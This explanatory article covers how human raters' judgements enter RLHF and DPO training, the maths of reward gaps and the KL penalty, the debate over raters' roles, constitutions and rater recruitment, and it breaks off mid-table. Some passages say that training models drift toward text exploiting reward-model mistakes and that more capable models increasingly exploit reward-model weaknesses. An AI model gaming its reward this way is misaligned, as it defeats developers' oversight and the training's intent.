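# Human raters in RLHF: whose judgements shape model outputs and how their roles should be documented

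## How human ratings become model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before this stage, the model learns which words tend to follow which from a very large collection of documents. That skill alone does not make it follow requests, and the model reproduces whatever the documents contained, including abuse and errors. The people who read and judge its answers during RLHF are the raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers), and the developer is the organisation that trains the model and sets up their work.

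Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summarisation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used it at OpenAI to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which answered many kinds of requests. Their procedure, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, became standard.

Raters' choices change how a model treats everyone who uses it. This raises the question of whether the model ends up with the values of the raters, the people who wrote their instructions, or the developer. Some hope that a record of who contributed what could also explain why the model answers as it does. Addressing either issue requires knowing how a rating gets into a model.

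### From example answers to a trained model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests a user types), some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, each of which records a rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer.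 In one test, such models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on, roughly the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other.

In the last stage, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model, trained on the contractors' comparisons, scored these new answers without any human rating them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A developer can then collect fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

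If several raters judged the same answers, somebody also has to choose a rule for combining their judgements before the reward model learns from them (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

This training had a large effect for the effort involved. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that GPT-3's original training took 3,640 units of computation, while training on the example answers took about 5 and the reinforcement learning took 60. The two later stages, guided by some 40 people, therefore used less than 2% of the original computation.

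### What a 70% majority does to a model

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers. The chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and this chance approaches 100% as A's lead in reward grows. The formula can also be used in reverse to infer reward gaps from ratings. If 70% of ratings favour A, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training the reward model means searching for scores whose gaps fit all the comparisons at once. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten points to every answer's score would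 not change any predicted choice.

The gap of 0.85 measures how lopsided the ratings were. It would be the same if seven in ten raters firmly preferred A, or if every rater found the two nearly equal and chose A seven times out of ten. The reward model's scores don't distinguish between these cases.

The next question is how hard the training should push. If the model chased reward alone, it would drift towards whatever strange text happened to score highest, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI's researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the one trained on example answers. A number written β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution to this trade-off: the trained model's probability for an answer is its starting probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled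 so that the probabilities add up to one. Divide the expression for A by the expression for B and the rescaling cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

new odds of A over B = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point. Here is the rule applied to the 70% case, for a model that at first wrote the two answers equally often and for one that wrote A only one time in ten (counting just these two answers).

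| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

With β at 1 and an even start, the model's answers split as the ratings did. With β at 0.1, the same ratings produce a model that practically never writes B, although 30% of the ratings favoured it. No rater asked for this result, which follows from the β an engineer chose. The last column shows that at moderate β, the starting model's influence can outweigh a clear majority of raters. Lowering β also amplifies errors in the reward model. If the reward model overstates a gap by 0.3, the odds are off by a factor of about 20 at β = 0.1. Real training runs only approximate this solution, so the table shows the direction and rough scale of these effects.

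Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective in fewer steps. The rule above can be rearranged to show that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability, plus a constant that all answers to the prompt share. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities instead of rewards, so the developer can adjust the model directly to fit the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results as good as or better than those of PPO-based training, without reinforcement learning. Türkoğlu notes that in the paper's test on summaries, with models of at most six billion parameters, GPT-4 acting as judge gave DPO a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%.

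RLHF and DPO provide different evidence for tracing a model's behaviour back to people. RLHF produces a reward model that an investigator can test separately, and most of the answers it scored had no human rating. DPO trains only on pairs of answers that have already been judged. It produces no separate reward model, but an investigator can compute the implied reward by comparing the trained model with its starting point.

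### Whose judgement enters

Raters provide the human feedback that RLHF is named for, but they work within constraints chosen by other people, some of whom never think of themselves as contributors.

- Those who set the policy decide what the model should be like. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a written constitution, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in that document.
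- Guideline writers turn policy into instructions. At OpenAI the researchers put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. On a harmful request the two orders of priority can favour opposite answers.
- Vendors find, screen and pay raters. Some now sell finished training tasks as well.
- Raters write example answers and compare or score the model's. Coyne separates three roles they can have: applying the developer's judgement, supplying evidence, or deciding on behalf of a public.
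- Reviewers check the raters, for instance against gold labels (answers fixed in advance), and may remove those who give too many unexpected ones.
- Experts write tasks, tests and rubrics, a rubric being a list of criteria for scoring one task. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports on five sets of tasks that experts built for the vendor Surge AI. Training on the software set alone raised the model's score on a programming benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%.
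- Users supply prompts, and sometimes verdicts. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a chat may enter training if the user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or otherwise agrees to it. Data from employees' use of internal models may go in too.

The engineers who set β and decide how much of each kind of data to use also belong on the list. They don't judge answers, but the table above shows how one of their settings can affect a minority view.

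### The human share in 2026

InstructGPT got its reward from human comparisons alone. Developers now get much of the reward from two other sources. The first is checkable rewards, where a program runs the model's code against tests, or compares the model's answer with a known solution, and sets the reward accordingly. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes reinforcement learning on rewards of this kind, or on rubric scores, as a standard stage of training. The second is AI feedback, in which a model rates outputs, usually under written principles or a rubric.

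NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the mixture of training sources in unusual detail. The example answers came largely from other companies' models. Kimi K3 wrote the mathematics and science solutions, and the chat data included fresh answers from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. During the reinforcement learning that followed, each answer went to either an automatic checker or a reward model, depending on the task. NVIDIA then trained several specialist "teachers" from the resulting model and had one student model learn from all of them. The alignment teacher, which covers chat and human preferences, learned mainly through RLHF with newly collected preference data. In the first round of teaching the student, the alignment teacher received 20% of the prompts, the teacher of agentic tasks (long jobs with tools) received 35%, and the reasoning teacher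 received 25%. In the second round, which aimed partly at chat quality, the alignment teacher's share was 30%.

Those figures are only a rough measure of the human share of the training. They leave out some RLHF that the student went through before the teachers were involved, so they could understate that share. They could also overstate it, because the alignment teacher's rewards came from a model that scored its answers rubric by rubric, and human preferences therefore reached the teacher indirectly.

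Older scoring models returned only a number. A newer kind, the generative reward model, is a language model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and developers can give it instructions. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers explain that they built a bigger one because models increasingly find and exploit weaknesses in the reward model as they become more capable. Theirs also accepts written principles, so between rounds of training the team could look for weaknesses in the chat model and target them without retraining the reward model. This shifts influence from raters to staff, because a staff member who rewrites a principle can change what the training rewards before any rater has judged anything new.

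For tasks that a program cannot check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes dropping the older reward models and having the model in training judge its own answers using rubrics. The developer reports that this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". A small set of ratings used to train a judge may still matter a great deal, because it affects every score the judge gives.

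Developers also reuse some human ratings collected by others. The RLHF data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA model, combined the public HelpSteer3 collection of human judgements, part of a set of 140,000 votes by visitors to the Arena website (where people compare chatbots' answers) and synthetic safety data. Many of the people whose preferences shaped that model were therefore not working as raters for NVIDIA.

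Human raters still contribute most where no program can check whether an output is good. Style is the clearest example, followed closely by long-form writing. For research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that human preference supplied the main signal, while rewards for format and model-judged quality served as side constraints. Contested norms also depend on human raters because there is no correct answer to look up. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked people whether an AI agent's response leaked private information, then trained a reward model using the fraction who thought it did as the target.

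Safety work relies on human raters for some tasks but not others. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour. But NVIDIA used no human raters when it trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. One model wrote the attacks and a program checked whether they had worked. Human judgement remains the standard in evaluation when the aim is an answer that people like, and NVIDIA planned the second round of teaching for Nemotron 3.5 Super with Arena-style comparisons in mind.

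Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ratings are most trustworthy when one answer is clearly better than the other, and least trustworthy on value-laden questions such as political neutrality or harm, where raters may have no preference or make one up on the spot. Checkable rewards have replaced human ratings on many tasks with a clear right answer, so the judgements left to people are increasingly the kind that is hardest to collect well.

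## Deciding what the raters' judgements are for

A developer has to decide what it wants from its raters when a question has no answer to look up. Suppose ten raters read a chatbot's response and six call it offensive, while the developer's own staff see nothing wrong. If the developer hired the raters to judge as the staff would, the six made a mistake and the staff can overrule them. If it hired them to learn something the staff did not know, the six votes are a reason for the staff to reconsider. If it promised to let the raters decide, it has to reject the response, whatever the staff think.

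Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the developer's beliefs and preferences to cases its staff have no time to judge. If the staff disagree with a rating, it gives them no reason to change their view.

When a rating serves as evidence, it gives the developer a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about a community's opinions, such as whether people there would take offence. A rater who gives evidence about facts needs to know the subject. Evidence about opinions can come from a rater with an unusually good sense of what other people think, or from ordinary members of a representative sample, who supply it just by answering, as in a poll.

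If raters have authority, their ratings give the developer a reason to act even when its staff think the raters are wrong. A single crowdworker doesn't have this authority. Coyne argues that a group could acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents. He compares the group to a small legislature. An obvious objection is that the developer recruits and pays the raters and chooses the questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and that a developer could do the same. This reply holds only if the developer does refrain from interfering. A practical test of any claim to authority is therefore whether the developer has followed the raters when its own staff disagreed.

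### What each role requires

Each role affects how raters are recruited, how their task is worded, and how their judgements are checked and combined. The table follows Coyne's analysis, except for the checks in the last two rows. He says little about what should replace agreement there, so those entries are inferences from his account.

| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
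|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the staff do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels from staff, agreement between raters | One verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | One verdict |
| Evidence about opinions | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Would most people here find this offensive? | Whether the sample matches the community | The share giving each answer |
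| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Whether the selection and the vote were fair | A rule that members can accept as fair |

Most of these entries depend on what a disagreement between raters means. Under extension, two raters who disagree cannot both match the staff's judgement, so at least one is wrong. The same is true when raters judge facts. In both cases, agreement is a useful check, and reducing the ratings to one verdict loses little.

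When raters are surveyed for their opinions, disagreement is part of the finding. If 30% of a community find a phrase offensive, a perfectly representative sample will split 30 to 70, and a developer that drops the 30% to raise its agreement figure makes the survey inaccurate. When raters have the authority to decide on the public's behalf, disagreement is normal, as it is among other representatives. Checking their answers against gold labels from staff would measure only how closely the public resembles the staff. Coyne leaves the choice of voting rule to arguments about fairness, with majority rule as a starting point.

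Coyne thinks the authority and evidence roles are fairly compatible, since people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random. Authority and extension are incompatible, because anything that keeps raters' judgements close to the staff's removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the developer itself wants to follow the community's standards. It should then pick raters who know the community, even if they rarely think like the staff.

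### Two pipelines from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates for the contractor team in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, the researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about, because they could not legally hire by demographic group. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a score of 6 for the writing, though the final choice was subjective.

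The guidelines defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples, and the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness, but a contractor could prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, contractors were told to pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

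When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model tends to hedge like this partly because their instructions told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing people who agreed with the researchers therefore did not produce unusually high agreement among the raters, although the comparison between the groups was not designed to test this. To save money, most comparisons of model outputs had only one rater, so there were rarely several judgements to combine.

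Coyne's reading is based on a passage in which the researchers say they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the same passage, they also name the preferences of the contractors and of OpenAI's customers. Those customers supplied many of the prompts, and their waiting list had started with OpenAI employees. Extension describes what the researchers intended better than it describes everything that influenced the model.

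Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took nearly the opposite approach at Anthropic. They wanted to test training techniques, and mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in a separate task where they tried to provoke bad behaviour.

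The researchers began with US workers who held the "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept the people whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They vetted workers from Upwork in a similarly light way and banned a few people for very poor work, but they did not use agreement to select workers.

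The workers' freedom had limits. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful and, in a page of detailed guidance, warned them not to reward invented facts or websites. They also wrote that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. About 30 regular workers discussed difficult cases with the researchers on Slack.

On a sample of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers made the same choice about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bai and colleagues called this poor. The figure is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measures agreement among contractors. Gold labels did not suit open-ended conversations. Having workers review each other's choices also failed, because people who raised harder topics got lower agreement scores. The better reply was harder to pick out in those conversations, so selecting raters for agreement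 would have excluded some of the most ambitious ones.

Coyne classes this pipeline as evidence, pointing to the researchers' hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. That seems right but incomplete, because the researchers mostly postponed choosing a role for the judgements. They wrote that they had avoided the underlying question of how a deployed assistant should behave, and that researchers alone should not answer it. They suggested, among other things, an independent organisation that would build a public set of preference data with input from a wider range of people.

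### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

A pipeline can go wrong when its parts give the raters' judgements different roles. Coyne calls this self-defeat. A clear example is a survey of community standards that removes raters who disagree with the staff. He finds milder cases in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 pipelines. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood, which suggests that it wanted their judgements as evidence, but then tested them against the researchers' own labels. Anthropic chose workers for their independent judgement but then discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which mixed in the researchers' judgement. Coyne allows that this may have been necessary in practice.

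The OpenAI case can be read more kindly. Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so they may themselves have wanted to follow those preferences, which is the exception Coyne allows. If so, the question about groups was sensible, but the 75% agreement test on sensitive speech worked against their goal.

Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't tell raters which role they have. A rater who must decide whether an answer is "harmless" could apply company policy, personal conviction or a guess about public opinion. If raters choose differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of judgements about different questions. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. His guess is reasonable, but he offers no experiment that separates this cause from others, such as raters having to compare answers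 of nearly equal quality.

Misattribution is the most serious of the three because it misleads people outside the company. A developer might announce that a panel of citizens decided how its chatbot discusses abortion, when its own staff chose the example answers, wrote the guidelines, dismissed panellists who strayed too often from the gold labels and kept the right to reject the result. If the chatbot later causes harm, the developer can blame the panel, although the panel could never impose a result that the staff opposed. Coyne likens this to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham, and suggests calling it "responsibility laundering". It does not require anyone to lie. Each step looks like ordinary quality control, and it is only clear that the staff kept control when the steps are considered together.

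### Juries assembled by a moderator

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) designed a method for deciding whose judgement a system should follow when groups disagree. They tried it on software that detects toxic online comments. Such software usually learns the majority's label for each comment, but theirs learns to predict how each annotator would rate it. A practitioner then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The program draws matching annotators from the data and predicts their votes on a new comment. It repeats the draw many times and combines the results into a verdict.

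Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for the test. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries that the original dataset implied. Using these juries changed 14% of the software's classifications.

Coyne cites jury learning as a clear case of authority because its justification rests on who the jurors are, but the case looks weaker by his own conditions. The jurors never see the comment. Instead, a model predicts how each juror would rate it, and these predictions count as the votes. The average error in predicting a juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model. The moderator also decides who sits on the jury and can change its membership after seeing the verdict, and the software calculates the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Authority therefore rests with the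 moderator. Still, the moderator has to state whose judgement counts, which is not stated in a majority vote over a ready-made dataset.

### Constitutions in place of raters

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method of AI feedback in which a model judges responses by a set of written principles, which researchers call a constitution. Anthropic's researchers used the model's judgements instead of human comparisons about harm, but kept crowdworkers' comparisons for training the model to be helpful.

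When the developer writes the constitution, its staff gain influence. Coyne observes that an instruction to raters such as "avoid harmfulness" has so little detail that it encodes hardly any of the developer's preferences, whereas specific principles encode some of them. He also notes that the model's interpretation of the words comes from its pretraining data. Millions of people who have written online therefore help determine what counts as "respectful", without being asked. The crowdworkers lose their say about harm. In Anthropic's earlier sample, they had disagreed with the researchers in more than a third of comparisons, and a developer that replaces them with its own principles no longer collects those dissenting judgements.

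*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends the exchange as more transparent because the public can read and debate a constitution, while the choices of crowdworkers are opaque. The constitution's text is transparent, but its application is less clearly so. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

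### Letting the public write the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write the principles for a model. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements.

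The researchers still made many choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates and proposals that could not be carried out through a constitution, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss it. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

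The scoring requires more than a majority, because strong opposition in either group is enough for a statement to fail, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes this as a kind of majority rule. A minority too small to form one of the two groups cannot block a statement this way.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it (the Public model) showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and harmless. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why scientists hold that it was real, while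 the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

One result shows the difference between treating people's judgements as authoritative and treating them as evidence of their opinions. A representative sample chose the Public model's principles, but on political survey questions its answers resembled Americans' opinions less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this happened because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the participants' preference for impartiality. Someone who wanted the model to reflect public opinion would call the result a failure, but someone who wanted the public to decide how a chatbot should behave would not.

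The experiment shows that public principles can change a model. It does not show whether the public had authority, because a team can train a test model without committing the company to using it. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and many disputes about behaviour are such conflicts.

### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

OpenAI has tried asking the public about a document it already uses, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says it defines how the company wants its models to behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training and evaluation. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

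OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English, but they did not read the Spec. Each person ranked four answers to prompts that OpenAI had chosen, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. The reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

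The 80% figure depends partly on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, that another model might rank the answers differently, and that this one had already learned from human preference data. The same problem arises whenever a model applies a constitution.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. The immediate result was a set of edits for the next version of the Spec, and the researchers did not measure how those edits changed a model's answers.

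In Coyne's terms, this was evidence about opinions. OpenAI learned what people preferred but kept the decision for itself. It had a fair reason, since participants judged single answers and had no occasion to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale political manipulation. It also disclosed the review and the rejections, so a careful reader can see who decided. Yet OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a key goal and opened its account by saying that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and a survey that informs a developer's decisions doesn't change who makes them.

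### Arguments for choosing a role

Coyne advises developers to look first at what would make an answer to the question correct. If the answer depends on facts, the developer needs evidence about those facts. If it depends on a community's beliefs or values, the developer needs evidence about opinions. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, no evidence will end the dispute, and the developer has to choose between extension and authority.

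The developer's property rights are an argument for extension. A company has an interest in how its product talks to people, because its reputation is at stake and perhaps its free speech too. But a model's answers also affect people who never agreed to the company's terms, and Ouyang and colleagues list the broader population among those with a stake. Ownership is a good argument when the effects stay between the company and its customers, but it weakens as they spread to other people.

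Accountability is another reason to treat raters as an extension of the developer, because the developer then clearly answers for the result. Treating their judgements as evidence or as authority spreads responsibility and could leave nobody to answer for a harm. But a developer that convenes a panel can still answer for how it chose the panel, what it asked and whether to release the model, just as governments keep some of the blame for agencies they created. The accountability argument is strongest against informal delegation, where nobody has written down who decided what.

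Democratic legitimacy is a reason to give raters authority, because extension lets a few employees set rules for a very large number of people. Coyne treats this argument as conditional, since philosophers dispute how far anyone should democratise AI. A thousand American adults also have no evident right to decide for users in Kenya, and OpenAI's wider survey excluded many people by requiring them to read English. Majorities can treat minorities badly, so the choice of raters and voting rule matters a great deal when raters have authority.

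### Four tasks

Coyne assigns a chatbot's tone, such as whether it sounds excited or neutral, to extension, because no fact decides it and outsiders have little claim to a say. The developer can recruit raters who share its taste, show them examples and correct them when they stray. It may also want evidence about what customers like. The choice is less simple when tone affects people's wellbeing. Whether a cheerful reply helps someone in distress is partly a question of fact, so the developer cannot answer it by taste alone.

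Coyne's example of political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He recommends authority, even though the question has a factual answer, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It would be better to divide the task. A representative group could decide whether the model should answer, but no vote should change the fact of who won. The participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* seem to have wanted something close to this division, as their model answered more questions that evidence could settle and declined more questions of political opinion.

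Offensiveness calls for evidence about opinions. Coyne asks whether it is offensive for a model to reproduce offensive words from popular songs. A developer would take a representative sample, ask what the community would think and keep the full distribution of answers. If 30% object, someone must still decide whether that is too many. That decision is a matter for extension or authority, and presenting the cut-off as a survey result is misattribution.

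When raters judge answers to a question about medication dosage, their judgements serve as evidence about facts, so they need to know the subject. Adding raters helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 raters independently has a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 92% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 25% of the time, and adding more such raters makes it worse. A confident answer can easily mislead people who lack the means or time to check it. Bai and colleagues saw this when their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

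One answer can raise several of these questions. A rater who picks the better of two replies about a painkiller, for example, judges the tone and the dose at once. Coyne therefore recommends a separate pipeline for each question, with its own raters, wording and checks, although this costs more. Somebody must then decide how much each result counts when the warmer reply is slightly less exact about the dose, and Coyne points out that this decision also has to fall under one of the three roles. The InstructGPT researchers made this decision themselves when they told contractors to put helpfulness first during training.

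## Choosing raters, and how much the choice changes the model

Once a developer has chosen a role for its raters, it has to find them. The evidence suggests that the choice of raters affects a model's values but does not settle them, so a model that learns from young graduates will not necessarily judge as they do. People from different groups rate the same answers differently, and training on one group's ratings changes a model. But in an experiment that varied both the raters and the handling of their ratings, the handling usually had a larger effect.

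### Where to look for raters

| Source | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General crowd | Cheap judgements that most readers can make, such as which answer is clearer | A few prolific people may supply most of the data |
| Balanced or representative panel | Measuring how a community's opinions divide, or deciding on its behalf | Somebody must choose the community and the traits to balance |
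| Domain experts | Facts, professional tasks, rubrics | High cost, and no special claim to decide matters of taste or politics |
| The developer's staff | Applying company policy, writing gold labels | A narrow range of experience |
| Users | Finding out what people want in real use | Volunteers select themselves |
| Models prompted to answer as members of a group | Trying out a questionnaire before people see it | Stereotypes can take the place of the group's views |

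A panel of raters can be inexpensive. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) paid about $6,000 for 27,375 ratings from Americans and Germans, or 22 cents each. The same money would buy 40 hours of work from one professional paid $150 an hour, a rate some now get.

The harder problem with a panel is deciding whom it should represent. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think a panel that truly represents the world's population is hardly possible, so a developer has to choose a population and then the traits that matter. Gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality are obvious traits, but cultural background is harder to measure. They also question whether proportional representation is the right aim. If the text a model first learned from neglects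 a minority, including that minority in proportion does nothing extra to correct the neglect. A developer could deliberately recruit more people from that group, but it would then have to defend the new proportions.

User feedback doesn't solve this problem, even though people in 193 countries could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT by January 2024. González Barman and colleagues point out that these users were probably younger and better educated than the public, that a subscription fee narrows the group further, and that some people are more inclined than others to give feedback. Collecting more feedback from the same kinds of people doesn't make the group more representative.

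### The market for professionals

The InstructGPT contractors were mostly young and well educated, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis. Since then, the part of the market that sells professional knowledge has attracted the most attention. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some of whom earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that such firms contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers.

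Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, has become one of the largest of these firms. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), investors valued it at $10 billion and Surge at $25 billion, and Mercor's roughly 30,000 paid trainers included cooks and osteopaths as well as lawyers and doctors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total. That averages about $133 each a day, less than one hour's pay at $150. Either most contractors work short hours or most earn far less than the headline rates, and probably both.

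Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes who takes the work: corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers taking a side job, and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find jobs. The brokers it names include Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and their customers include OpenAI and Meta.

These accounts classify the workers mainly by occupation, which matters when the question is factual. But a developer that also has its medical experts judge tone, because it already employs them, will get a highly educated group's taste as well as its knowledge, and readers can't tell from occupation alone how that taste differs from other people's.

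### How far ratings vary with the rater

To measure such differences directly, Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. They aimed for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country. Each person read five exchanges with a chatbot and scored every answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

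All the prompts were about gender. An uncensored model with seven billion parameters wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to answer as, for example, a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The set therefore contained far more offensive material than a commercial chatbot would produce. About three raters rated each of the 1,761 exchanges.

The researchers then estimated how much each trait changed a rating when the others stayed the same. Their percentages describe changes in odds. For example, "men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did" means that the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men, not that men's scores were 18% lower. The last column below converts the odds into probabilities. It shows how likely a member of the group in the first column would be to describe an answer in the way listed if a member of the comparison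 group had a 50% chance of doing so.

| Raters | Compared with | Judgement | Change in odds | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotyped | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
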